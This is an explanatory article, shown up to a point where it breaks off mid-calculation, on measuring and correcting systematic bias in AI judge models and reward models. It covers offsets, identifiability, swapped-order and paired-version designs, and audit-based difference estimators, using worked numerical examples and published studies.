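# Estimating Systematic Bias in AI Judges and Reward Models from Sparse Audits

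## What is a systematic bias in an AI evaluator, and when does it matter?

Developers of AI systems need to evaluate large numbers of outputs, such as chatbot answers, summaries, mathematical proofs and code. People are slow and expensive graders, so developers now leave much of this work to automated evaluators, which are models or programs that score outputs. The most common are judge models and reward models. A judge model is a language model that takes an output and written instructions, often including a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two outputs. A reward model learns from people's preferences between outputs to give each output a single number, and developers then train another model to produce outputs that score higher. The roles overlap in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*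 that judge models' rubric scores are now used both in benchmarks and as training rewards.

All these evaluators make errors. Some errors raise scores as often as they lower them, and these average out over many outputs. A systematic bias makes scores too high or too low on average. Detecting it requires comparing the evaluator's scores with reference labels. A reference label is the result of an audit, which is a check of one output by a more trusted source, such as an expert, a test or a known answer. The label stands in for the output's true quality, which the developer wants to measure but may never observe directly.

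Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers from a chatbot. A judge model scores each one from 0 (worthless) to 1 (faultless), and experts grade 100 of them on the same scale. The developer wants to know the average true quality of all 10,000.

### Offset and noise

The simplest model of the judge's scores has three parts:

score = true quality + offset + noise

The offset is the average of score minus true quality over a stated population of outputs, here the 10,000 answers. A positive offset means the judge scores too high on average, and a negative offset means it scores too low. Noise is the remaining error on each answer, and it averages to zero over the population. An audit can't measure the two separately on a single answer. It gives only a residual, which is the judge's score minus the reference label. For example, a score of 0.85 against a label of 0.60 leaves a residual of +0.25, which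 combines the offset with the noise on that answer. The model is only approximate near the ends of the scale, since a judge cannot give 1.05 to an answer whose true quality is 0.95.

The offset has other names. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, calls the average of judge score minus human score "signed bias". Work that borrows from the study of human examiners calls it "severity", usually with the sign reversed, so a severe judge has a negative offset.

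Suppose the true average of the 10,000 answers is 0.60, the offset is +0.10, and the noise on a single score has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the errors on different answers are independent, the standard deviation of the noise in an average of n scores shrinks to 0.20 divided by the square root of n, but the offset remains +0.10.

| Scores averaged | Noise left in the average | Offset left in the average | 95% interval around an average of 0.70 |
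|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.661 to 0.739 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.696 to 0.704 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.6996 to 0.7004 |

None of these intervals contains 0.60. The larger sample is worse in one respect, because a reader will take its narrow interval as a sign of accuracy. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make this criticism of public language-model leaderboards, which run more comparisons when rankings are unstable and so narrow the interval around a biased estimate. In a simulation by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the judge passed 90% of correct answers and failed 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 answers per run, the nominal 95% interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that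 accuracy where the judge's two kinds of error balanced.

Asking the same judge again does not remove its systematic bias either. Tiwari had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet LLaMA scored 23.04 points higher than the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely among themselves, and Qwen scored 9.54 points higher. Both models are old and weak by 2026 standards, but with any judge, repetition removes only the variation between runs.

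Offset and noise need separate measures, because a judge can do well on one and poorly on the other. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) reports both for five judges that graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Grok 4.3's scores differed from the human expert's by 13.03 percentage points on average, the most of the five, but its errors were in both directions and mostly cancelled, leaving an offset of only +2.01 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller average error, 11.35 points, but a larger offset, +6.10. If those figures carried over to the 10,000 answers, Grok would estimate the overall average more accurately, while Claude would typically be closer on a single answer.

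### Biases that vary with the output or over time

An offset is an average, so it exists even when the judge's errors differ across kinds of output. Calling the offset *constant* is the stronger claim that the judge adds the same amount to every output.

Many biases depend on features of the output instead. A judge might add 0.02 to answers in plain prose and 0.18 to answers with headings and bullet points. If half of the 10,000 answers have such formatting, the offset is 0.10, as before. If the next version of the chatbot formats 90% of its answers, the offset rises to 0.164 although the judge has not changed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 for a formatting preference, using pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (simple markup for headings, lists and bold type). The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded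 the share for prose by 0.10 for GPT-4o and by 0.40 to 0.76 for the other four. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on a subsample of the pairs. Preferences for longer answers, or for whichever answer comes first, are biases of the same kind.

A bias can also change over time. If the offset falls from +0.10 in January to +0.04 in June, a chatbot's score drops by 0.06 even if its quality has not changed. The cause may be a new prompt or a new version of the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judge models on student essays, includes five pairs of model versions to test for such shifts. The developer may not know that a version has changed. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their judges twice, eight days apart, under the same undated model names, and could not rule out that an unannounced update contributed to the differences between the runs.

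### Where a constant offset cancels

Suppose a second chatbot answers the same questions and has a true average of 0.55. With an offset of +0.10, the judge's averages are 0.70 for the first chatbot and 0.65 for the second. Subtracting one from the other removes the offset, so the difference of 0.05 is correct even though both averages are too high. With 10,000 answers from each chatbot, the noise in the difference is about 0.003, so the developer can rely on the ranking without any audits, provided the offset is the same for both.

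That proviso can fail if the two averages come from different judges. As Katoch and colleagues point out, a model with a lenient judge can then outrank a better one with a strict judge. It can also fail if the same judge treats the two systems differently. If the second chatbot had an offset of +0.17, its average would be 0.72, ahead of the better system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones, which would make real differences look smaller. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a reversal on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. A statistical correction that assumed equal judge errors for two models produced a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

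A constant offset cancels out completely when a reward model is trained. The training data are comparisons, and the standard Bradley–Terry model makes the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depend only on the difference between their scores. Adding 0.1 or 100 to every score therefore fits the comparisons equally well. This means a raw reward has no meaningful zero, and its offset is defined only after somebody has tied the reward to a scale of quality. A constant offset also does not change how outputs are ranked when the reward model is used to train another model. The danger there is a bias that varies between outputs, because it pushes the trained model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

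### Where it does not cancel

Bias matters when the developer reports an **absolute score**. If the developer publishes an average of 0.70 for a chatbot whose true average is 0.60, a customer who compares it with a perfect score of 1 sees a shortfall of 0.30 instead of 0.40. The error would cancel in a comparison with a second system that had the same error, but here there is no second system.

**A pass threshold.** Suppose the developer shows users only answers that score at least 0.80. Of the 10,000 answers, 2,000 deserve to pass and another 1,800 have true scores between 0.70 and 0.80. Ignoring noise, the judge's offset of 0.10 makes those 1,800 pass too. The pass rate rises from 20% to 38%, and nearly half of the answers that pass should have failed. The size of the error depends on how many answers fall just below the threshold. If only 100 did, the pass rate would be off by one percentage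 point. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level mathematical proofs, provides a real example. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge model Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%.

The developer has promised to release the chatbot only if its average true quality is at least 0.65. The judge's average is 0.70, and its interval, 0.696 to 0.704, is entirely above 0.65. But the true average is 0.60, so the release breaks the promise even though the evidence for it looks very strong. A harsh judge can cause the opposite error. With an offset of −0.10, it would give a system whose true average is 0.70 an average score of 0.60, and the developer would hold back a system that meets the criterion.

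The developer can make this decision safely with a biased judge if the size of the bias is bounded. If the audits established that the offset was no larger than 0.04, a judged average of 0.70 would guarantee a true average of at least about 0.66, and the release could go ahead. A constant offset also cancels out if the criterion is that the new version must be at least as good as the current one under the same judge. The same happens if the developer sets the bar on the judge's own scale, by running the judge on answers that experts consider just good enough.

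### Correlation and agreement do not measure the offset

Developers commonly defend a judge by citing its correlation with human ratings, but correlation cannot show whether the judge is systematically biased, because the formula subtracts the average from each set of scores before comparing them. If three answers have reference labels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and the judge scores them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every score is 0.1 too high.

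The reverse also happens. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, a GPT-5.4-mini judge correlated moderately (0.76) with blind human reviewers, and its score for a typical solution was 10.8 points away from their average. Averaged over all solutions, however, its scores were only 0.01 points below theirs.

Agreement on pass or fail verdicts is a little more informative, because it limits how large the offset can be. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests question answering about statutes, compared its judge with human raters and found that they agreed on 88.3% of answers. In 10.8% of cases the humans accepted an answer that the judge rejected, and in 0.9% the judge accepted one that the humans rejected. The judge therefore marked 62.1% of the answers correct and the humans 72.0%, an offset of −9.9 points. The disagreement rate is the sum of the two kinds of error,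 11.7%, while the offset is the difference between them, so an agreement rate of 88.3% is compatible with any offset between −11.7 and +11.7 points. To guarantee an offset within 2 points from agreement alone, a developer would need a judge that agreed with people on at least 98% of answers.

### How large the offsets are

Gonzalez and colleagues made one of the more careful measurements. Forty-eight experts and seven judge models graded the same set of more than 1,300 proofs, which five AI models had written for 272 problems. The four most generous judges inflated grades by an average of 0.18 (Claude Opus 4.5), 0.20 (DeepSeek-V3), 0.30 (Qwen 2.5 Max) and 0.36 (Llama 4 Maverick) on a scale of 0 to 1. Newer models have since replaced these four. Abdoli and colleagues tested more recent judges and found smaller offsets, from −1.12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to +6.56 for Qwen Plus, though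 only one human graded each answer.

The bias varies in sign as well as size. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three judge models from 2026, and a classifier named Jev, with human ratings on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts. On six of the seven sets, all four scored below the human raters on average. The gap was widest on essays by learners of English, where people put 36.3% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, and none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that language models tend to give essays lower scores than people do. A developer who subtracted 0.2 from every essay score because judges were generous on the proofs would therefore have increased the error.

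All of these figures are measured against a reference label, which has its own faults. On the learners' essays, the human label was the average of several ratings and often fell halfway between two levels. For the Decider, a classifier from the company Perplexity, Rao and Callison-Burch obtained an offset of −0.46 levels when they rounded those halves up, −0.23 when they left the averages unrounded, and almost exactly zero when they rounded down. Human graders can also be biased. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts marked more leniently than their Iraqi ones, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues against treating human judgment as a gold standard, partly because people defer to signs of authority in a text. If the experts who check the 100 answers are too generous by 0.03, the developer's audits will put the judge's offset at 0.07 when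 it is really 0.10.

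## When can the bias be told apart from true quality?

Each score is a single number, but two unknowns go into it: the true quality of the output and the judge's offset. Suppose again that the developer's 10,000 answers have an average score of 0.70. The true average may be 0.60 with an offset of +0.10, but it may also be 0.70 with no offset, or 0.75 with an offset of −0.05. Add any amount d to the quality of every answer, take d away from the offset, and every score stays the same:

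(quality + d) + (offset − d) + noise = quality + offset + noise

More scores from the same judge give a more precise estimate of the sum of quality and offset, but they can't separate the two. The only constraint is that average quality must lie between 0 and 1. With an average score of 0.70, the offset must therefore be between −0.30 and +0.70, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Engineers call a quantity observable, and statisticians call it identifiable, if enough data of the available kind could determine it. In *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, Zhao, Duncan and Howey (2015) call two states of a system distinguishable if some input leads to different outputs, and a state observable if it is distinguishable from every other state near it. For the developer, "0.60 with an offset of +0.10" and "0.70 with no offset" are indistinguishable states.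 Telling them apart takes a measurement that would give different results in the two cases.

### Adding more judges

A second judge adds an equation, but it also adds an unknown, since it has an offset of its own. With k judges, the developer has k average scores and k + 1 unknowns. Suppose three judges score the same 10,000 answers and their averages are 0.70, 0.66 and 0.74. The second judge is then 0.04 harsher than the first, and the third is 0.04 more generous. These differences are reliable, because the true quality is the same in all three averages and cancels out. The offsets themselves remain open:

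| True average | Offset of judge 1 | Offset of judge 2 | Offset of judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Individual scores, like averages, cannot separate true quality from the part of the offset that all the judges share. Three judges scoring 10,000 answers give 30,000 scores for only 10,003 unknowns (10,000 qualities and three offsets). But many of those scores follow from the others, so even without noise they provide only 10,002 independent equations, one too few. With 50 judges, there would still be one equation too few.

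A developer could get around this by assuming that offsets average to zero across judges, which would make the panel's mean score right, but the evidence for that assumption is poor. The four evaluators that Rao and Callison-Burch tested were all too harsh on most sets of texts, so their average was too low as well. Zhao and colleagues describe the engineering version of a panel, in which several sensors measure the same variable and a notable difference between their readings indicates a fault. This method can detect a fault in one sensor, but not an error that all the sensors share, such as every reading being 0.1 too high.

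### Following the scores over time

Perhaps a long record of scores would separate the two, since quality changes and a constant offset does not. Suppose the developer runs the judge every week on new answers from the chatbot:

q(t) = a × q(t−1) + random change

b(t) = b(t−1)

score(t) = q(t) + b(t) + noise

Here q(t) is the average true quality in week t, b is the offset, and a sets how much of one week's quality carries over into the next. Engineers call this a state-space model. The first two lines describe how the hidden quantities change, and the third describes how they produce the measurement.

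We can check whether q and b are observable by leaving out the random terms and writing down how much each measurement depends on this week's q and on b.

| Measurement | Weight on q | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|
| Score this week | 1 | 1 |
| Score next week | a | 1 |
| Score t weeks from now | a to the power t | 1 |

Solving for two unknowns requires two independent rows, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. The number of independent rows is the rank. The first two rows make up the observability matrix, whose determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × a = 1 − a. If a = 1, the determinant is zero and the second row repeats the first.

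At a = 1 it is zero, and every later row is also (1, 1), so the rank stays at one however long the record gets. Each week's quality is then last week's plus a random change. Scores of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75 could come from a chatbot that improved from 0.60 to 0.65 under a judge with an offset of +0.10, or from one that improved from 0.70 to 0.75 under an unbiased judge. The weekly changes in quality are the same in both cases, so the model fits both equally well.

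If a is below 1, the rank is two. Quality then tends to return to a fixed mean, and q measures its distance from that mean. If the developer knows that the mean is 0.60, and the scores hover around 0.70, the offset must be +0.10. The alternative explanation, that quality was 0.10 higher throughout, no longer fits because nothing in the model would keep quality above its mean week after week.

But this separation depends on the developer knowing the mean. A developer who believes the mean quality is 0.65 will conclude that the offset is +0.05, so any error in the assumed mean produces an error of the same size in the offset. If the developer treats the mean as a third unknown, the original problem returns, because the mean and the offset both have weight 1 in every score. It also seems unlikely that a chatbot people are trying to improve would keep returning to a known level.

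Even with the right mean, the record helps little when a is close to 1. Suppose quality changes at random by about 0.01 a week and the developer has 100 weekly averages with almost no noise. The standard error of the estimated offset is then about 0.009 at a = 0.9, but about 0.06 at a = 0.99, which is more than half the size of the offset.

### What an audit adds

An audit measures quality without going through the judge, so its row in the table is (1, 0). The score's row (1, 1) and the audit's row form a matrix with determinant −1 whatever the value of a, so the rank is two. The developer no longer has to assume anything about how quality changes. The developer also doesn't need to audit every week, because a constant offset measured in January is still the same in June.

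In practice, an audit checks one answer, not the weekly average. True quality cancels out of that answer's residual, leaving the offset plus noise. The developer can then estimate the offset and subtract it from the average score of all the answers.

Rank determines whether an estimate is possible at all, and a single audit is enough to supply it, but the estimate may be imprecise. With noise of 0.20 on each score, one residual of +0.25 gives a 95% interval for the offset of −0.14 to +0.64, so the offset could be negative or positive. A hundred audits would cut the standard error from 0.20 to 0.02. More data of the same kind will improve precision but will never supply missing rank, for which the developer needs a different kind of measurement.

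Writing the row as (1, 0) also assumes that the reference label has no offset of its own. If the experts have an offset r, the residuals average b − r, and the developer has three unknowns but only two kinds of measurement. The algebra treats an expert as another judge, so an expert's grade counts as an audit only if there is an outside reason to believe that r is close to zero. That reason is strong for a known answer to an arithmetic question and weaker for an expert's impression of an essay. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model that combines verdicts from people and judge models, makes the assumption explicit by starting from the premise that a trained rater is more likely to report the true verdict than any particular alternative.

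### Bias as an extra unknown in engineering

Engineers face the same problem when a sensor reads too high or too low, and they usually treat it as above, by adding the bias to the list of things to estimate. Gupta, Hauser and Johnson (2007), in *Inferring the Composition of a Trader Population in a Financial Market*, call this the simplest way to remove a bias, and cite a 1969 paper by Bernard Friedland on bias in recursive filtering. A recursive filter, such as the Kalman filter, predicts the next measurement from its current estimates, then corrects those estimates in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual measurements.

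Engineers add the bias to the end of the filter's list of hidden quantities, a method they call state augmentation. In the matrix that updates the list at each step, the bias's row has a 1 in the bias's column and zeros elsewhere, so the bias passes forward unchanged and the other quantities don't affect it. A second matrix sets how the bias enters the measurement. Gupta and colleagues also add no random change to the bias, although they mention that a user could. The weekly model of the judge is the smallest possible case, with one quality, one bias, and a weight of 1 for each in the score.

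They tried the method on hourly dollar–yen exchange rates from 1993 and 1994. They modelled the rates as the result of competing groups of traders and included one bias term that shifted the predictions. The errors were still biased in one direction with this term included, and they suggest that a more complex model of the bias might have removed the rest.

An unknown can be added to the list and still be unobservable. Yi, Wan and Li (2018), in *Exactly Decoupled Kalman Filtering for Multitarget State Estimation with Sensor Bias*, use the same augmented list to track several targets with several biased sensors. Before applying any filter, they assume that the observability matrix has full column rank, which means it has as many independent rows as there are unknowns. Without that condition, the filter would still run and produce an estimate, so the failure is easy to miss.

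The estimate would come from the filter's starting guesses. Suppose the developer's first guess is a quality of 0.65 and an offset of zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a = 1. If the average score is 0.70, the filter splits the unexplained 0.05 evenly, giving a quality of 0.675 and an offset of +0.025. If the developer had started with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the offset, the same score would have given a quality of 0.69 and an offset of +0.01. Neither offset is near the true +0.10, and later scores would barely change the split.

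Yaqubi, Hejrati and Mattila (2026), in *Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Serial Rigid Manipulators*, describe a case in which the bias is observable only some of the time. They simulated a hydraulic boom with a gyroscope on each moving part. Each gyroscope measured the part's speed of rotation plus a constant bias, such as 0.002 radians per second. Adding up readings with that bias to track the boom's angle would produce an error of nearly 7 degrees after a minute. The filter also calculated the angle between neighbouring parts separately, from accelerometers. That measurement did not drift, so the growing gap between the two angles revealed the bias.

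They note that the gyroscope's bias about the joint axis is observable only through this drift. But when the boom shakes hard, the accelerometers give no usable angle, and the filter drops the angle's row from its measurements. While the row is missing, the bias is unobservable, just as a judge's offset is when nobody audits. During the first second and a half of shaking, one joint's estimated angle was wrong by as much as 17 degrees. The researchers held back the bias estimates until three seconds had passed, and the estimates then converged to the true values. Their analysis tolerates gaps in the angle measurement as long as enough accepted measurements fall within a fixed window, though the gaps loosen the bound on the error. A developer who audits every few weeks relies on the same tolerance for gaps.

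Sometimes a known curve can replace the second measurement. Zhao and colleagues studied a battery whose voltage sensor had an unknown bias. The voltage depends on how full the battery is, and the current shows how much charge has left it. A real battery's voltage follows a curve, so the voltage drop per unit of charge shows how full the battery is, and the bias can be calculated from that. If the voltage fell in a straight line, every unit of charge would lower the reading by the same amount. A high reading could then mean either a biased sensor or a fuller battery, and the bias would be unobservable. A judge whose scores flatten near the top of the scale also has a curve, but to use it the developer would have to know its shape and change quality by known steps, and both would take audits.

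### Comparisons between outputs

When a judge chooses the better of two answers, a constant offset cancels out, but a bias that depends on a feature of the answers, such as length, does not. A common remedy is to add a term for that feature to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate the judge's preference for it along with each answer's quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone are not enough to estimate both.

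Their model gives the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the judge prefers answer A, which it sees first, to answer B:

log-odds = (θA − θB) + c (xA − xB) + κ

θ is the quality of an answer. The feature x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount δ, which turns θ into θ + δx, and reduce c by δ. The log-odds become

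(θA + δxA) − (θB + δxB) + (c − δ)(xA − xB) + κ

and the terms with δ cancel. The probability of every possible verdict is unchanged, for any δ. The comparisons therefore determine only θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality, and κ. A judge that likes elaboration, looking at answers of equal quality, behaves exactly like a fair judge looking at elaborate answers that are better. With 30 answers, the model has 32 unknowns (30 qualities, c and κ) and a rank of 30. One missing dimension is the harmless lack of a zero point in any Bradley–Terry model. The other is the split between quality and bias.

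They admit that the mathematics is old and familiar to psychometricians. But they object that people who correct judges for length report the coefficient as if they had measured it.

They also checked the result on real verdicts. For each set of answers, they fixed c at one value, refitted all the qualities and κ, and recorded the log-likelihood, which measures how well the best fit explains the verdicts. They repeated this for values of c up to one unit either side of their estimate. An earlier version of their test held the qualities constant as c changed, and the fit got much worse, but only because the qualities could not adjust to compensate.

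They did this for four judges, with three sets of answers of each size per judge, or 48 sets in all, each containing 16 to 80 answers. If the verdicts had contained any evidence about c, some values of c would have fitted better than others. The log-likelihoods of the best and worst values differed by 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets, even the largest, which had 6,320 comparisons each, 26 times as many as the smallest. (A difference of one nat makes the data about 2.7 times as probable.)

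### What a prior does with the missing information

Software that fits this model does return a single value of c, because it combines the verdicts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before any data arrive. The usual prior holds that qualities cluster around a common value and that c is probably near zero. Xu and colleagues derive the estimate that results:

estimated c = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)

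N is the number of answers, φ is apparent quality, and Cov and Var are the covariance and variance across the answers. A larger λ keeps the qualities closer together, and a smaller τ keeps c closer to zero.

Suppose 15 of 30 answers are elaborate, and their apparent quality is 1.0 higher on average than that of the terse ones. With λ = 1 and τ = 3.2, close to the loose setting in the paper's main experiments, the formula gives c = 0.99, so nearly the whole advantage counts as bias. With the same verdicts but τ = 0.1, it gives 0.07, so nearly the whole advantage counts as quality. Choosing τ by its fit to the data does not solve this, because it only selects among splits between bias and quality that the priors created.

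The loose prior in effect assumes that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones on average. The correction is right if this holds, but it removes part of the elaborate answers' quality if they really are better. In the group's simulations, the correction helped less as the true correlation between quality and elaboration grew, and it became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It also did harm on SummEval, a real dataset of machine-written summaries with human scores, where people tended to give longer summaries higher marks. Correcting for length reduced the share of the truly best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43.

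A correction for length and format did much better on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. In a subset where the worse answer is deliberately attractive on the surface, it raised agreement with people from 58% to 86%. But the researchers had fitted this correction to human verdicts, which supplied information missing from the comparisons alone.

Their estimates of c for fifteen judges depend on the prior, so the estimates can be used to compare those judges with each other but not to measure bias in absolute terms.

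### The same content in two versions

The split is impossible because each answer has its own quality and only one value of x. Xu and colleagues change this by writing each answer twice, once tersely and once with added clauses that sound authoritative and contain no information. The two versions share one θ. When the judge compares them with each other, the quality terms cancel:

log-odds for the elaborate version, shown first = c + κ

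With the order reversed, the log-odds for the elaborate version are c − κ, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives c. If c were 1 and κ were 0, the judge would choose the elaborate version of the same content 73% of the time. The model can then use c to correct the comparisons between different answers.

Applied to the same sizes of answer set, the paired design produced real evidence about c:

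| Contents, each in two versions | Evidence if every version has its own quality | Evidence if the two versions share one quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Even 10.8 nats is a large difference, since it means the best value of c in the range makes the verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst. Once the design has the necessary rank, more data help; 26 times as many comparisons gave 16 times as much evidence. The prior still has some influence, but a developer can reduce it by weakening the prior or collecting more verdicts. With 40 contents, the estimate differed by 0.09 from the one without a prior when λ was 0.2, and by 0.66 when λ was 5.

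Both columns use the same verdicts and differ only in that the second assumes the two versions of an answer have the same quality. Xu and colleagues present the design as restoring the missing information instead of adding an assumption. This is slightly overstated, because the design replaces the assumption that elaborate answers are no better *on average* with the assumption that *this particular rewriting* leaves quality unchanged. The second assumption is much easier to defend, particularly when the versions differ only in clauses with no content, and the developer can judge it by reading both versions. It is still open to doubt for other features. Soumik's human annotators, for example, slightly preferred markdown to prose with the same content. If headings make an answer easier to use, a judge is partly right to prefer them, but the paired design would count the whole preference as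 bias.

A paired design also measures only the feature that the developer varied. In a separate test on pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate answer every time, but judges marked answers down for obvious filler. A developer who measured "length bias" by padding answers would have wrongly concluded that judges penalize length.

### The same pair in both orders

The term κ was observable all along, because the order of two answers can change while the answers stay the same. Zhang and colleagues write out the calculation. In their notation θ is the strength of the judge's preference for A over B in a given pair, and β is its preference for the first position:

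log-odds for A when A comes first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds for A when B comes first = 2θ − 2β

θ is the sum of the two lines divided by 4, and β is their difference divided by 4. Suppose a judge chooses A over B 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when A comes second, leaving ties aside. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so β is about 0.25 and θ about 0.45. Without the position effect, the judge would choose A 71% of the time. The developer can estimate all of this without an audit. With only one order, the developer would know the sum θ + β but could not separate the two.

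Judges usually return a verdict without a probability, so one swapped pair gives little information about β, and estimating it takes many pairs. The method assumes that the position effect is the same size for every pair and that the judge has no other bias.

The second assumption limits what a swap can achieve. If the judge also favours elaborate answers, it favours them equally in both orders, and that preference becomes part of θ. Swapping removes the position effect, but the judge's remaining preference may still be far from true quality. For five judges that favoured elaborate answers, Xu and colleagues tried to find the five best of 30 answers by a majority vote over both orders. The vote found 61% of them on average, the same as with no correction.

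### Which biases need outside labels

Both designs change the feature that triggers the bias and hold quality fixed. When developers can do this, they can measure the bias without audits.

| Bias | What the developer changes | What has to be true | Are audits needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two judges' offsets | The judge, on the same outputs | The outputs are identical | No |
| Preference for the first or second answer | The order of the same pair | Order does not affect quality | No |
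| Preference for elaboration or formatting | The style of the same content | The new style is no better or worse | Only to check that condition |
| Preference for longer answers that also contain more | Nothing suitable, since length and content change together | – | Yes |
| Offset of a single judge | Nothing, since the offset is in every score | – | Yes |
| Offset that all judges share | Nothing, since the offset is in every score | – | Yes |

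The offset is the hardest case because no feature triggers it. A developer can remove the headings from an answer, but can't produce a version that the judge scores without its offset. Even the paired design can't determine the zero point of the quality scale. It can show how much a judge overrates elaborate answers relative to terse ones, but not whether it scores the terse ones correctly. This doesn't matter for a ranking, but the release rule in the earlier example required an average true quality of at least 0.65. To apply that rule, the developer needs to know the zero point, which only a reference label can supply.

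The labels also have to record the quantity being estimated. Zhang and colleagues prove that if raters must choose between A and B, it can never be determined from their choices how often the two answers were equally good. A 60% to 40% split could occur with no ties, or with ties in half the pairs, A better in 30% of all pairs and B better in 20%. If the developer wants to know how often a new chatbot is no better than the old one, the experts' form needs an option for ties.

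## How does a random sample of audits estimate the offset in numerical scores?

The developer needs reference labels to measure the offset because the judge's scores alone don't reveal it. Labels are expensive, so the developer can audit only a small share of the answers. If the developer picks that share at random, they can estimate the offset by subtracting the average reference label from the average judge score, and use a short formula to estimate the likely error.

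### The difference estimator

Take a new batch of N = 10,000 answers. The judge scores all of them, and experts grade n = 100 that the developer has picked at random. Then

estimated offset = average residual over the n audited answers

estimated quality = average score over all N answers − estimated offset

If the judge's average is 0.72 and the average residual is +0.09, the estimated quality is 0.63.

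Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and we assume for now that the labels equal true quality. The offset is the average error over all 10,000 answers. The average error in one sample may be higher or lower than the offset, but because every answer has the same chance of being audited, its average over all the samples the developer could have drawn is exactly the offset. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The average score is average quality plus the offset, so subtracting the estimated offset from the average score gives an unbiased estimate of average quality.

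A random sample can estimate the offset even when the judge's errors vary between answers. The earlier judge that favours formatting has errors of 0.02 on plain answers and 0.18 on formatted ones. If half the batch is formatted, a random 100 will contain about 50 of each kind and give an average residual near the offset of 0.10. If the sample happens to include 60 formatted answers, the estimate will be 0.116. The difference of 0.016 is sampling error, which shrinks with more audits. The developer doesn't need to know that formatting affects the judge. Auditing some kinds of answer more often than others also works, provided the developer weights the residuals to correct for the unequal audit rates.

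The judge must be independent of the audits. If the developer had rewritten the judge's prompt until its scores matched these 100 labels, the residuals on them would probably be smaller than on the other 9,900 answers, making the estimated offset too close to zero. Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that evaluation tools rarely separate the labels used to adjust a judge from those used to check it.

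Survey statisticians have long called this method the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, with any machine-learning model in place of the judge. People working on AI evaluation now usually call the general method prediction-powered inference.

### Where the offset still has to be constant

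The estimate of 0.63 is an average for this batch, and correcting the scores of individual answers is harder. In the formatting example, subtracting 0.10 from every score leaves each plain answer 0.08 too low and each formatted answer 0.08 too high. These errors cancel in the average. But a developer who shows users only answers with corrected scores of at least 0.80 would reject some good plain answers and pass some poor formatted ones.

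Applying an old correction to a new population is risky for the same reason. If the next version of the chatbot uses more formatting, subtracting 0.10 will no longer be enough. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) looked for such failures in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using five chatbot configurations that answered 4,961 prompts, with reference labels from GPT-5. They fitted a curve from judge scores to labels on one configuration, then checked the average residual on the others. The curve carried over to three, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31. A few audits of each new system would reveal an error of that size.

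### How precise the estimate is

Both averages have sampling error, and their variances add:

variance of the estimate = var(score)/N + var(residual)/n

The first term comes from treating the 10,000 answers as a sample of everything the chatbot might write, and the second comes from the audits. The formula is exact when the audited answers are separate from the N scored ones. Here the audited answers are among the N, but the overlap makes almost no difference when N is a hundred times n.

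Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the residuals 0.30. The variance is then

0.25²/10,000 + 0.30²/100 = 0.000006 + 0.0009

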